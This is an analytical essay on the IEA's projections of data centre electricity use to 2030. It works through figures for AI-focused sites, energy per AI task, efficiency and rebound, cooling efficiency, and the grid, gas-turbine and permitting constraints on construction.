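AI-focused data centres use more electricity than accelerated servers alone, since their total includes cooling, storage and networking. If their consumption grew by 50% to reach 150 TWh in 2025, it was about 100 TWh in 2024, which is 1.6 times the figure for accelerated servers that year. Growth of 30% a year would bring accelerated servers to about 300 TWh in 2030, and the 465 TWh projected for AI-focused data centres is again about 1.6 times as much.

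The constant ratio suggests that the IEA may have taken the electricity used by accelerated servers and added a proportional share of everything else, rather than listing AI sites one by one. Servers use about 60% of a typical site's electricity, so total consumption is about 1.6 or 1.7 times server consumption. The IEA's model has no separate category for AI-focused sites, and it labels the split in its chart "server type". The IEA doesn't explain its method, however, and the comparison mixes figures from two reports.

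If this guess is right, "AI-focused data centres" partly refers to a share of the world's equipment, some of which is in buildings also used for ordinary computing. The IEA expects many data centres to combine AI and ordinary computing. Adding up the electricity use of known AI sites could then give quite a different total from the IEA's.

### The terawatt-hours behind the tripling

The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times the 2025 level, so they used less than 155 TWh in 2025. All other data centres use 480 TWh in 2030 (945 minus 465), which is about 40% more than in 2025 according to the June slides. Their 2025 consumption was therefore about 343 TWh (480 divided by 1.4). Subtracting this from the 2025 total of 485 TWh leaves about 142 TWh for AI-focused sites, the lower end of the range.

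A round estimate of 150 TWh fits both statements. The next table uses this estimate, the IEA's totals and the IEA's 50% growth rate for 2025.

| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Average growth, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 100 | 150 | 465 | 50% | 25% a year |
| All other data centres | 316 | 335 | 480 | 6% | 7% a year |
| Total | 416 | 485 | 945 | 17% | 14% a year |

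AI-focused sites account for about 70% of the growth in consumption both in 2025 and over the following five years. Their share of the total rises from about 31% to 49%.

By coincidence, 465 TWh is also the difference between the headline totals of 485 and 950 TWh. AI-focused sites account for about 315 TWh of that growth, and other data centres for the remaining 145 TWh or so.

AI-focused data centres consumed around 150 TWh in 2025. If that exactly triples while the total for all data centres rises from 485 to 950 TWh, consumption at other data centres also grows, from about 335 to 500 TWh. It would shrink only if AI-focused sites had consumed more than about 232 TWh in 2025, or 48% of the total.

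The tripling is consistent with the projection in *Energy and AI*. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities in the United States, that report projected that demand from AI-optimised data centres would more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030. Demand grew by 50% in 2025, so a tripling from the 2025 level is a 4.5-fold increase from 2024. The multiple fell because the base year moved, as it did when the projection for the whole sector changed from "more than double" to "double".

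The slowdown in growth within the projection is more significant. If electricity use at AI-focused sites kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach about 1,140 TWh in 2030, more than the Base Case gives for all data centres. Even if that rate lasted only two more years, they would use nearly 340 TWh in 2027, and growth would then have to drop to 11% a year for them to use the projected 465 TWh in 2030.

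There are good reasons to expect some slowdown. The 50% rise in 2025 was about 50 TWh, and the same percentage rise in 2029 would require several times as much equipment. The shipment projections also imply slower growth, with chip sales rising by only 17% a year. However, demand has been growing very fast. The IEA reports that major AI companies tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in the year before its April 2026 report. If chip makers expand production faster than Omdia expects, the figure for AI-focused sites will be too low.

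Electricity consumption by other data centres grew by about 6% in 2025, and the IEA projects that it will grow by slightly more than 7% a year. The difference is within the uncertainty of the 2025 estimate, and there is no sign that the IEA expects AI to displace ordinary computing. This part of the projection could be too high if companies put off replacing conventional servers because memory is expensive or because they are spending the money on AI chips.

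### Why "AI factory" capacity can triple in 18 months

The IEA uses satellite images to track the construction of what it calls AI factories, large data centres designed specifically for AI. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of slightly more than doubling every year. Electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. These figures can both be right because one measures capacity and the other electricity use, and they cover different groups of data centres.

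The satellite figure comes from the IEA's analysis of 21 large, new AI data centres in the United States, each with a planned capacity of between 600 megawatts and 5 GW. Their combined capacity grew from about 2 GW to just over 6 GW in the year and a half to early 2026. The percentage growth is high because the group had barely existed two years earlier. The consumption figure covers the whole world and includes many older sites that are no longer expanding.

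Satellite images also don't show how many servers are running. The IEA estimates capacity from completed floor space, which shows how much equipment a building could hold. The owner still has to install the servers, connect the power and find enough work for them, so floor space tends to grow before electricity use does.

Timing widens the gap further, because capacity is measured on a single date and consumption over a whole year. A 1 GW site that opens on 1 October counts in full towards year-end capacity but can use at most a quarter of a full year's electricity.

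Most of the growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres in 2025 must have come from sites outside the satellite sample. Even if all 4 GW of the sample's added capacity had been full of servers and running at 60% of its rating throughout the year, it would have used 21 TWh, compared with growth of about 50 TWh at AI-focused data centres worldwide. The true contribution was lower because much of the space opened during the year or was still filling up.

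The images are more useful as an early sign of future demand. The 21 sites are planned to have at least 600 MW each, or at least 12.6 GW in total, so builders had completed no more than about half of the planned capacity by early 2026. At 60% utilisation, 12.6 GW would use about 66 TWh a year, a fifth of the growth in electricity use that the Base Case projects for AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030.

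## Energy efficiency of AI hardware, software and buildings

In April 2026 the IEA reported that the electricity needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year, but it left its projection for 2030 almost unchanged. The two can be consistent because the IEA's model is based on the number of servers, not the number of tasks. Better chips and software therefore lower electricity use only if companies buy fewer chips or run them less, while more efficient buildings lower it directly.

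### Where each kind of efficiency enters the projection

| Kind of efficiency | Measure | Recent change | Place in the IEA's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Calculations per unit of energy | Up 30–40% a year over the past decade | None of its own: the formula has the chip's power but not its output |
| Task | Electricity per answer, image or video | Down at least tenfold a year | None of its own: it can change how many chips companies buy and how hard they run them |
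| Building | Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | World average down from 1.53 in 2020 to 1.41 in 2024 | Multiplies the electricity used by the computing equipment |

Electricity use can rise even as chips become more efficient. According to data from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Energy and AI*, Nvidia's H100 chip does 80% more calculations per watt than the older A100, and the B200 does 60% more than the H100. The B200 is therefore 2.9 times as efficient as the A100. It also draws 2.5 times as much power, so it does about seven times as many calculations. A company that replaces each A100 with a B200 uses 2.5 times as much electricity, but one that replaces seven A100s with a single B200 cuts power from 2,800 to 1,000 watts.

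More efficient software can also increase the work a chip does without reducing its electricity use. Suppose a chip draws 1 kilowatt and each task takes 1 watt-hour (Wh), so the chip completes 1,000 tasks an hour. If better software cuts the energy per task to 0.1 Wh, the chip can complete 10,000 tasks in an hour while still using 1 kilowatt-hour.

If customers still want only 1,000 tasks, the chip is idle most of the time, but electricity use falls by well under 90%. A server that draws 35% of its maximum power when idle draws 74% when 60% of its computing capacity is in use, and 39% when 6% is in use. A tenfold gain in software efficiency would therefore cut its electricity use by just under half, and the owner would have to switch machines off to save the rest.

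The IEA says that its projections "incorporate substantial improvements in energy efficiency". They can only include improvements in the energy efficiency of individual tasks implicitly. The companies that project server shipments presumably allow for better software when they estimate how many chips customers will want.

### How much energy a task uses

The first official figures from AI companies are low. The IEA cites three estimates from 2025:

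- **Google:** 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini models.
- **OpenAI:** 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query.
- **Microsoft Research:** a median of 0.34 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), calculated from the bottom up.

The IEA uses these figures to estimate how much electricity it would take to replace every conventional web search with a simple AI text query. It assumes 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, a deliberately high average. Over a year, that comes to about 3.6 TWh, less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025. At OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, the total would be 1.2 TWh.

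For its 2025 report, the IEA worked with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, to test openly available models on H100 chips. They measured only the electricity the chips used. A text task took about 0.3 Wh on a small model with 9 billion parameters and 4 to 5 Wh on one with 70 billion. An image took 1.7 Wh, and a six-second, fairly low-quality video took 115 Wh, enough to charge a laptop twice.

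The 2026 report extends the comparison to reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering, and to agents, which plan and carry out a job in several stages. The figures for text come from Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a standard test of open models, and again cover only the chips.

| Task in the 2026 comparison | Wh | Multiple of the simplest task |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 | 1 |
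| Text from a larger model that activates only some of its parts | 0.31 | 6 |
| Agent, without reasoning | 1.14 | 23 |
| Text from the 70-billion-parameter model with reasoning on | 7.6 | About 150 |
| Agent, with reasoning | 50 | 1,000 |

These results support the IEA's statement that heavy tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, though the figures for agents are estimates. The IEA assumed that an agent makes four to six successive calls to the model, and scaled up the measured energy by the amount of text processed. Real agents vary widely, and a long software job may need many more calls.

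The two reports' tests are a poor guide to progress over time. A 70-billion-parameter model used 4 to 5 Wh in the 2025 tests and 0.05 Wh in those a year later, a drop of at least 80-fold. Much of this drop probably comes from differences in the tests. For example, the 2025 tests measured isolated tasks, while operators usually process several requests together, which the IEA estimates roughly halves the energy per task.

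### Is the tenfold annual gain plausible?

The best single piece of evidence is Google's report that its energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. Google was reporting on its own service, but even if the true reduction were only a third as large, it would still be more than tenfold.

The general trends that the IEA cites are slower than a tenfold gain a year. One estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Improvements in chips add a factor of about 1.35 a year. If the first rate also applies to answering queries, the combined gain is 3.8-fold a year, and operators would need another factor of 2.6 to reach tenfold.

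Besides batching, companies running AI models can save energy by storing and reusing earlier calculations, using less precise numbers, scheduling work so that chips spend less time idle, and sending easy questions to small models. A tenfold efficiency gain in recent years therefore seems plausible for simple text. I would be wary of extending it to every AI task or to the whole period to 2030, and the IEA says that chip improvements are gradually slowing.

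Further efficiency gains on simple text would hardly change the 2030 total, because simple text already uses so little electricity. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which at 0.34 Wh each comes to 0.3 TWh a year. Training the best-known models doesn't use much either. The IEA estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 0.04 TWh, and that training all the large models in Epoch AI's database took about 1.7 TWh between 2020 and early 2025. By comparison, accelerated servers used about 62 TWh in 2024 alone.

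The remainder presumably includes video and image generation, recommendation systems, business software, and experiments that never led to a released model. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. According to the IEA, none of the companies that disclosed their energy per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses.

### How heavy tasks can outweigh the savings

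Suppose that every task starts at 1 Wh. Software then cuts the energy of a simple task tenfold, to 0.1 Wh, while a tenth of all tasks become agentic jobs 500 times as heavy as the new simple task, or 50 Wh each. The average is now:

0.9 × 0.1 Wh + 0.1 × 50 Wh = 5.09 Wh

Average energy per task has risen about fivefold, even though nine in ten tasks are simple ones that now use a tenth of the energy they did. If the number of tasks also triples, total electricity use rises about 15-fold. Heavy tasks need to make up only 1.8% of all tasks to cancel the saving on simple ones.

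The median task in this example uses 0.1 Wh, about a fiftieth of the average. A company could therefore truthfully report a falling median while its average electricity use per task was rising. Google's 0.24 Wh is a median for text prompts, so multiplying it by the number of all AI tasks wouldn't give their total electricity use.

The example leaves out efficiency gains on the heavy tasks. If both kinds of task used a tenth of the energy the following year and the mix stayed the same, the average would drop to 0.51 Wh, below where it started. Electricity use can keep growing only if people keep giving AI more tasks or heavier ones.

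In slides from June 2026, the IEA argued that planned investment and projected electricity use imply "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". A rough calculation supports this. In the Base Case, annual electricity use at AI-focused data centres rises by about 315 TWh between 2025 and 2030. At 0.34 Wh each, text queries alone would account for that increase only if there were about 2.5 trillion more of them a day, or about 300 for every person on Earth.

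The number is much less extreme for agents. The 50 Wh for an agent with reasoning covers only the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.03 to include other server equipment and by a further 1.09 to include the building, which would raise the figure to about 110 Wh. 315 TWh would then power nearly 8 billion agentic jobs a day, or about one per person. If efficiency improved tenfold, it would take about ten jobs per person per day to use the same amount of electricity.

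Generating video with AI could also use a great deal of electricity. The IEA estimated in 2025 that 100 TWh would be enough to generate about 950 million hours of video, only 1% of the hours that Netflix's customers watched in the second half of 2024.

### The rebound argument

The IEA expects efficiency to encourage more use of AI, an effect known as rebound. When rebound is strong enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

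1. Efficiency gains make each task cheaper.
2. Cheaper tasks lead people and companies to use AI more often.
3. Cheaper computing also makes heavy uses affordable, such as video and agents.
4. The growth in use exceeds the saving per task, so total electricity use rises.

Efficiency gains do make AI tasks cheaper, but mainly because each task occupies an expensive chip for less time; savings on electricity contribute little. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computers, according to the IEA. Spread over five years, that is about $9,000 a year, while a kilowatt running nonstop uses about $700 of electricity a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A gain that saved power without saving chip time, such as better cooling, would therefore cause much less rebound.

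The second step is harder to test because AI models have become more capable as well as cheaper, and people may use them more because the answers are better. Many people also use free services, so they benefit from lower costs only indirectly, through more generous usage limits.

There is good evidence that AI use is growing and some evidence that it is getting heavier. Major AI companies' revenue grew fivefold in a year while their active users tripled, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. Use also grew several-fold in a year on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, although its customers may not be typical. The IEA describes reasoning models as widely deployed and agents as already available on major platforms, but it has no count of how often people use them.

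The fourth step is consistent with 2025, when electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. If the energy needed for a task of fixed difficulty fell tenfold across all their work, these data centres did 15 times as much work as in 2024. That estimate is probably too high, since the tenfold figure may not apply to older kinds of AI, but even a threefold efficiency gain would imply 4.5 times as much work.

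The history of data centres is the best argument against assuming that rebound always follows efficiency gains. From 2005 to 2015, internet traffic, mobile broadband subscriptions and social media accounts each grew by more than 25% a year, while data centres' electricity use grew by only 3%. Efficiency gains offset nearly all of the growth, partly because companies moved work out of small, wasteful server rooms and servers came to use less power when idle. Neither change can be repeated on the same scale for AI servers, which are already busy and mostly in efficient buildings.

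Another objection is that demand for AI output has a limit, because people can read only so much. The IEA calculates that today's data centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The objection is strong for chatbots but weak for agents, which can work without anyone waiting for or reading each step.

In January 2025, investors briefly acted as if greater efficiency would reduce demand rather than cause a rebound, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with several innovations that cut computing costs. The IEA reports that the shares of key AI chip designers and energy companies fell by around 20% within about a week. Electricity use at AI-focused sites then grew by 50% in a year. One episode can't prove that efficiency caused the growth, but it is a reason not to cut a projection whenever a cheaper model appears.

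The IEA's projection requires only enough demand for companies to keep buying and running the chips that manufacturers are expected to ship. It doesn't depend on the stricter argument that efficiency itself causes the increase. While chips are scarce, companies mostly use efficiency gains to do more work on the machines they have. The Base Case could prove too high if, once chips are plentiful, demand for AI work grows more slowly than efficiency and companies cancel orders.

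### Cooling and PUE

In the 2025 Base Case, the world's average PUE falls from 1.41 in 2024 to 1.29 in 2030. The IEA estimates that this saves around 90 TWh. Computing equipment uses 733 TWh in 2030, and multiplying that by the 0.12 drop in PUE gives 88 TWh.

| Type of site | PUE in 2024 | Base Case, 2030 | High Efficiency Case, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Colocation and service provider | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
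| Enterprise | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| All sites | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.21 |

In the Base Case, average PUE improves because each type of data centre becomes more efficient, not because the mix of types changes. If every type kept its 2024 PUE, the changing mix would leave the average at 1.41 in 2030. Colocation sites account for about 53 TWh of the saving, which is more than half. Hyperscale sites account for only about 14 TWh because they have little overhead left to cut.

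The IEA notes that the cooling design, the ability to use liquid cooling and the local climate largely fix a site's PUE when it is built. Most of the improvement must therefore come from new sites. If existing colocation sites stay at 1.53, the electricity figures imply that new ones must average about 1.22. That looks achievable, since the best hyperscale sites already reach 1.1 to 1.2, though colocation companies have less control over the equipment their customers install.

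### What the 2025 and 2026 reports assume

The April 2026 report has much more evidence on energy per task than the 2025 report, but this evidence barely affected the projection. The 2025 report projected that models would keep getting more efficient, without giving an annual rate for tasks. The 2026 report gives the tenfold rate and puts much more weight on reasoning and agents. The projected computing capacity and electricity use for 2030 still fit an average PUE of 1.29.

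In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, data centres meet the same demand for AI and digital services as in the Base Case but use over 15% less electricity. In the 2025 version, the IEA assumes faster progress in software, hardware and infrastructure. It assumes that developers write more efficient code, users choose models of the right size for each task, more of the work runs on specialised chips, and businesses move their computing from enterprise sites to colocation and hyperscale ones.

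The IEA's data tables suggest that the move away from enterprise sites accounts for most of the efficiency gain in the High Efficiency Case. Enterprise sites had 14 GW of computing equipment in 2024. This rises to 32 GW by 2030 in the Base Case but falls to 2 GW in the High Efficiency Case. The High Efficiency Case's lower average PUE of 1.21 comes almost entirely from this decline, because the PUE of each type of site is nearly the same in both cases.

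Moving work from enterprise to hyperscale sites could also explain most of the reduction in equipment. The High Efficiency Case has 30 GW less at enterprise sites and 9 GW more elsewhere. If enterprise sites use 20% of their computing capacity and hyperscale sites use 50%, 12 GW of hyperscale equipment could replace the missing 30 GW. Since the case adds 9 GW, better software and chips would have to save only the other 3 GW. This estimate is rough because old servers do less work per gigawatt than new ones, but it leaves little sign of a large extra saving on AI.

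The assumption about enterprise sites is also hard to believe. Within six years, businesses would have to remove about 85% of the equipment they had in 2024, yet elsewhere in the same report the IEA describes the shift away from enterprise sites as "mostly tapped". A case built around much more efficient AI would instead have fewer accelerated servers at hyperscale and colocation sites.

In 2026 the IEA kept the High Efficiency Case largely unchanged, although it now departs from the Base Case somewhat later because of strong momentum in investment and the spread of heavier AI uses. The IEA's description of the case now includes a possible shift to edge computing, which means running AI on or near the user's own device. Small models on laptops and phones can use very little power. In one test that the IEA cites, a laptop's dedicated AI processor drew about 2 watts to recognise objects in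 images, while a graphics processor drew 23 to 51 watts. But the IEA's data centre total excludes electricity used by personal devices, so part of any reduction from edge computing would be consumption that had moved to those devices.

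## Grid, equipment and financing limits on construction

The IEA hardly changed its projection of data centre electricity consumption in 2030 between April 2025 and April 2026, although developers announced many more data centres and the largest technology companies planned to raise capital spending sharply. It argues that shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and chips make much faster growth unlikely before 2030. It expects the shortages to ease after that, when consumption could exceed its projection.

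The argument had its largest effect on the Lift-Off Case, the highest of the IEA's four cases. In the 2025 version, consumption triples between 2024 and 2030, which would take it to about 1,245 TWh. In the April 2026 version, it reaches 1,008 TWh, about a fifth less. The gap between the Lift-Off Case and the Base Case shrank from roughly 300 TWh to 63 TWh.

The bottlenecks are a good reason for that cut, but they explain the unchanged Base Case less well, because it is based on Omdia's projection of AI chip shipments rather than grid connections. Omdia presumably allows for customers who can't get power. If it allows for too few, some of the servers in the model will still lack power in 2030 and the Base Case will be too high.

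### From announced gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A planned data centre uses no electricity until its developer has built it, connected it to a power supply and started filling it with servers. Some planned capacity drops out at each stage. The example below follows 100 GW of announced projects to 2030, using assumed percentages for each stage.

| Stage | Assumed share of the previous stage | Result |
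|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | – | 100 GW |
| Built by 2030 | 50% | 50 GW |
| Connected to a power supply | 80% | 40 GW |
| Filled with equipment | 70% | 28 GW |
| Average power drawn | 70% | 19.6 GW |
| Electricity use over 8,760 hours | – | 172 TWh |

Multiplying the announced 100 GW by 8,760 hours would give 876 TWh, about five times as much. The share that developers build is the least certain of the percentages. Building 30% of the announced capacity would bring the total to 103 TWh, and building 70% would bring it to 240 TWh.

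The last two percentages are better supported. Together they imply that connected sites draw 49% of their capacity on average, close to the 48% implied by the Base Case for 2030. According to the IEA, the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, found higher averages at the sites it examined, with hyperscale sites drawing 75% of their grid-connected capacity and smaller colocation sites 57%. New sites probably draw a smaller share, because owners often ask for a larger connection than they need at first.

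A long queue of projects can be a poor guide to what will be built by 2030, as Texas shows. Connection requests from large users to ERCOT, the state's grid operator, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW in April 2025 and over 230 GW in January 2026. ERCOT's record demand is 85 GW. Data centres account for about 160 GW of the requests, twice the capacity of all the world's existing hyperscale and colocation sites.

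In the Base Case, US data centre consumption rises by about 202 TWh between 2025 and 2030. At an average load of 48%, that would take about 48 GW of new capacity. Developers have requested more than three times that much in Texas alone. Even if the Texas queue doubled again, the IEA would have little reason to raise its projection.

Requests in Britain are also far larger than the projection. The Institution of Engineering and Technology reports in *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* that 140 proposed UK schemes could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. The Base Case increase for all of Europe from 2025 to 2030 would need only about 10 GW at the same 48% load.

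Some requests to utilities are duplicates. Cyprus Mail's *Tariff wars threaten data centre boom slow AI growth* (2025) describes concerns that technology companies were approaching several US utilities at once, which would inflate the utilities' demand forecasts. Other projects stall. Fermi America, for example, plans a 17 GW data centre in Amarillo, Texas, and raised $746 million from investors. In April 2026 the site had no tenant and no buildings, and the company had just lost its chief executive, according to Energy Central, a website for the power industry. If built in full and run at 48% load, the data centre would use about 71 TWh a year, almost as much as all of Europe's data centres used in 2025.

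Lists of projects are more useful when they leave out the most speculative requests. Completing every project on Omdia's list would at least double the installed capacity of about 80 GW at hyperscale and colocation sites. The Base Case needs roughly 120 GW of new capacity of all kinds by 2030, so it is not especially cautious by comparison. Reaching that figure would require most of the projects on Omdia's list to open on time, along with others not yet announced.

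### Planned projects in the November outlook

The World Energy Outlook of November 2026 appears from press reports to emphasise the grid more. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole local system uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial website JRJ (2026). *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports the same finding and says the IEA expects 120 GW of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade, over three-quarters of it for AI-optimised servers.

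If the 120 GW of new capacity is counted from the end of 2025, it would need an average utilisation of 44% to bring consumption to 945 TWh and 49% to bring it to 1,000 TWh. Both rates are plausible for sites that are still filling up, so the 120 GW figure does not show whether the November projection of roughly 1,000 TWh is a real increase.

The IEA now tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite, up from the 21 US sites in its April analysis. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives their projected capacity as around 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. At 60% load, they would use just over 260 TWh a year. That is more than four-fifths of the growth the Base Case projects for AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030, although some of the capacity was already running in 2025.

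JRJ also reports tenfold growth in capacity within two years, presumably at the tracked sites. The growth started from a very low base, as in the US sample, but it shows that the bottlenecks have not stopped construction at the largest sites. Many of their owners probably secured land, equipment and power before the queues grew, so a slowdown caused by today's queues would appear only in 2028 or later.

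The summary of Morales's article calls power grids, not AI chips, the real bottleneck. This is a stronger claim than the IEA made in April, when it described the memory shortage as a binding limit on AI server production. Both limits can apply at the same time in different places, with some companies short of chips and others short of power.

### Grid connections and transformers

Most items a data centre needs take longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. The table shows when each would be ready if a developer, utility or manufacturer started in January 2026. Most of the lead times come from the IEA's April 2026 report.

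| Item | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Memory chip factory | About 2 years | 2028 |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | 2030–2034 |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | 2031 |
| Grid connection in a congested area | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 |

The lead times strongly support the IEA's view of the years to 2030. A developer that joined a five-year queue in 2026 would add nothing to consumption in 2030, however much money it had. Growth before then must come mainly from sites that are already near the front of a queue, are in areas with spare grid capacity, or have their own power plants.

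Developers often build data centres where the grid is already heavily used. According to the IEA, over half of the capacity in the global pipeline is in existing clusters, because companies want to be near customers, fibre-optic cables and skilled workers. Data centres use as much as 20–30% of the electricity in the areas around these clusters.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, probably delay fewer projects than grid connections do. A developer who orders them at the start of construction may receive them just as the building is ready. But utilities also need transformers for the substations that bring power to the site, so slow deliveries can lengthen the wait for a connection. Siemens Energy has increased its transformer production capacity by 20%, but its grid technology business still has a €42 billion backlog of orders.

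*Energy and AI* estimated that around 20% of planned data centre projects could face delays unless governments and utilities addressed grid risks. That estimate now looks low, since supply chains have tightened and queues have grown. It covers delays, not cancellations, so it can't be applied to the Texas queue, where a much larger share of projects will never open. The effect on the 2030 total depends on how long each project is delayed.

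Reforming the queue for grid connections could help sooner than building new power lines. Grid operators have to check whether the system can safely supply each proposed site, so speculative projects hold up serious ones. Many operators are introducing larger deposits and stricter deadlines, and some give priority to projects that are ready. Developers in Alberta, Canada, requested 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

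Grid operators can offer "non-firm" connections, which let them reduce a site's supply when the grid is under strain. This can get a data centre running years earlier, because utilities build grids for peak demand and most grids have spare capacity at other times. The data centre's owner must accept interruptions or keep batteries and generators to cover them. Non-firm connections are one of the few measures that could add a lot of capacity before 2030 without new power lines.

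### Gas turbines

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years. US buyers ordered about 54 GW, just over 40% of the world total, which implies total orders of about 135 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only about 50 to 60 GW a year, so they took orders for well over two years of production in 2025.

Data centres were only part of the cause of the queue for turbines. About 10% of the US orders, or 5 GW, were for turbines to power data centres directly. Another 24 GW came from states with high or fast-growing data centre demand, but utilities there were also preparing for new factories and electric heating. Orders outside the United States rose by a third, mostly for reasons unrelated to data centres. A fall in AI investment would therefore shorten the queue only somewhat.

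Manufacturers are expanding, but carefully:

- **GE Vernova** planned to reach 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028.
- **Siemens Energy** plans to go from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030.
- **Mitsubishi Heavy Industries** plans to increase capacity by 30%.

All three went through a long period of weak orders and don't want to be left with empty factories. The IEA finds that most manufacturers are increasing output at existing sites instead of building new ones. Their plans would increase supply noticeably around 2028 to 2030, but some of the extra turbines will go to customers who are already waiting. A power plant also takes time to build after its turbines arrive.

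### On-site gas power

Some developers plan to avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, nearly always with natural gas. Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, reports continued interest in off-grid plants after the November outlook. In April, the IEA estimated that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The IEA still counts electricity from these plants in its total for data centres.

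On-site plants need spare turbines because data centres aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, while a gas turbine is typically available for 85% to 95% of the year. Suppose that a 1 GW site runs on 50 MW turbines that are each available 95% of the time and fail independently. With 20 turbines, the site would have full power only 36% of the time. With 26 turbines, or 1.3 GW, it would be short of power for about two hours a year. If each turbine were available only 85% of the time, the site would need 32 of them, or 1.6 GW, to keep the shortfall below four hours a year.

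These results fit the IEA's estimate that owners must overbuild by 30% to 70%. The calculation leaves out failures that stop every turbine at once, such as a break in the gas pipeline, so a careful owner would add backup fuel or batteries. Owners also need batteries because power demand can change within a fraction of a second when thousands of AI chips start or stop together, much faster than a turbine can respond.

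Allowing for the overbuild, 15 to 27 GW of turbines could supply only about 9 to 20 GW of data centre demand. At the 70% load factor the IEA uses in its cost calculations, that is 55 to 120 TWh a year. Even the lower figure is large enough to affect the 2030 total if the sites would otherwise have had no power.

The IEA also says that on-site projects could cover 6–13% of the growth in US data centre capacity to 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If most of the projects' 9 to 20 GW is in the United States, and the country needs about 48 GW of new capacity, the share would be roughly 20–40%. The 6–13% range fits the growth in world capacity much better.

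Satellite images suggest that the bottom of the 15 to 27 GW range is realistic. The IEA tracked 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

About a fifth of the capacity, or 10.5 GW, was therefore under way in February 2026, and about 2.5 GW more was complete. The total of about 13 GW is just below the bottom of the range. Reaching 27 GW would require about twice that, and developers who haven't yet bought turbines may not receive them until after 2030.

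The IEA calculates that on-site gas power also costs more than grid electricity for large industrial users in much of the United States, where grid prices can be as low as $60 per megawatt-hour. With less reliable turbines, the cost of on-site power rises to between $180 and $220. In Europe it could reach $300, partly because gas costs about three times as much there. Europe's higher costs help explain why nearly all the projects are American.

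The owner of an AI data centre may still be willing to pay $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60. A kilowatt of constant demand uses 8.76 megawatt-hours a year, so the higher price adds about $1,200 a year, compared with the roughly $9,000 a year per kilowatt that the buildings and computers cost. Leaving them idle for a few months would cost more than a year of the expensive electricity.

On-site power has worked best as a temporary measure. The largest completed project, in Tennessee, began with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, and its owner scaled them back when a 150 MW grid connection became available. Many developers plan to use gas until they are connected to the grid and then keep the turbines as backup.

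### Permits and local opposition

Local opposition can stop a project that has financing and a power supply. The IEA cites figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, showing that opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects in the second quarter of 2025. Their combined estimated cost was $98 billion. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, this would be about 2 to 2.5 GW of capacity.

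If opponents held up that much every quarter, they would affect 8 to 10 GW a year, while the world needs to add roughly 24 GW a year to reach 120 GW by 2030. The actual loss would be smaller because some projects are only delayed and others move to a different town. One quarter is also a short period for judging a trend.

Many objections concern electricity bills. A utility may build lines and power plants for a data centre that opens late or never, and then recover the cost from its other customers. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed protections, including deposits, exit fees and minimum payments for up to 20 years. These also discourage speculative applications, so they could make the queues shorter and a better guide to future demand. But few states require data centres to cover the full cost.

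Governments mostly support construction. At least 37 US states offer tax incentives for data centres, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. China also supports the sector, but its senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects. If the government deliberately slows construction, China's consumption may fall short of the Base Case, which requires it to grow faster than it did in 2025.

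### Spending and capital markets

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely data centres. In April 2026 the IEA estimated that the leading cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion that year, an increase of 75%. Company plans have since risen slightly. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These four alone could spend about $740 billion.

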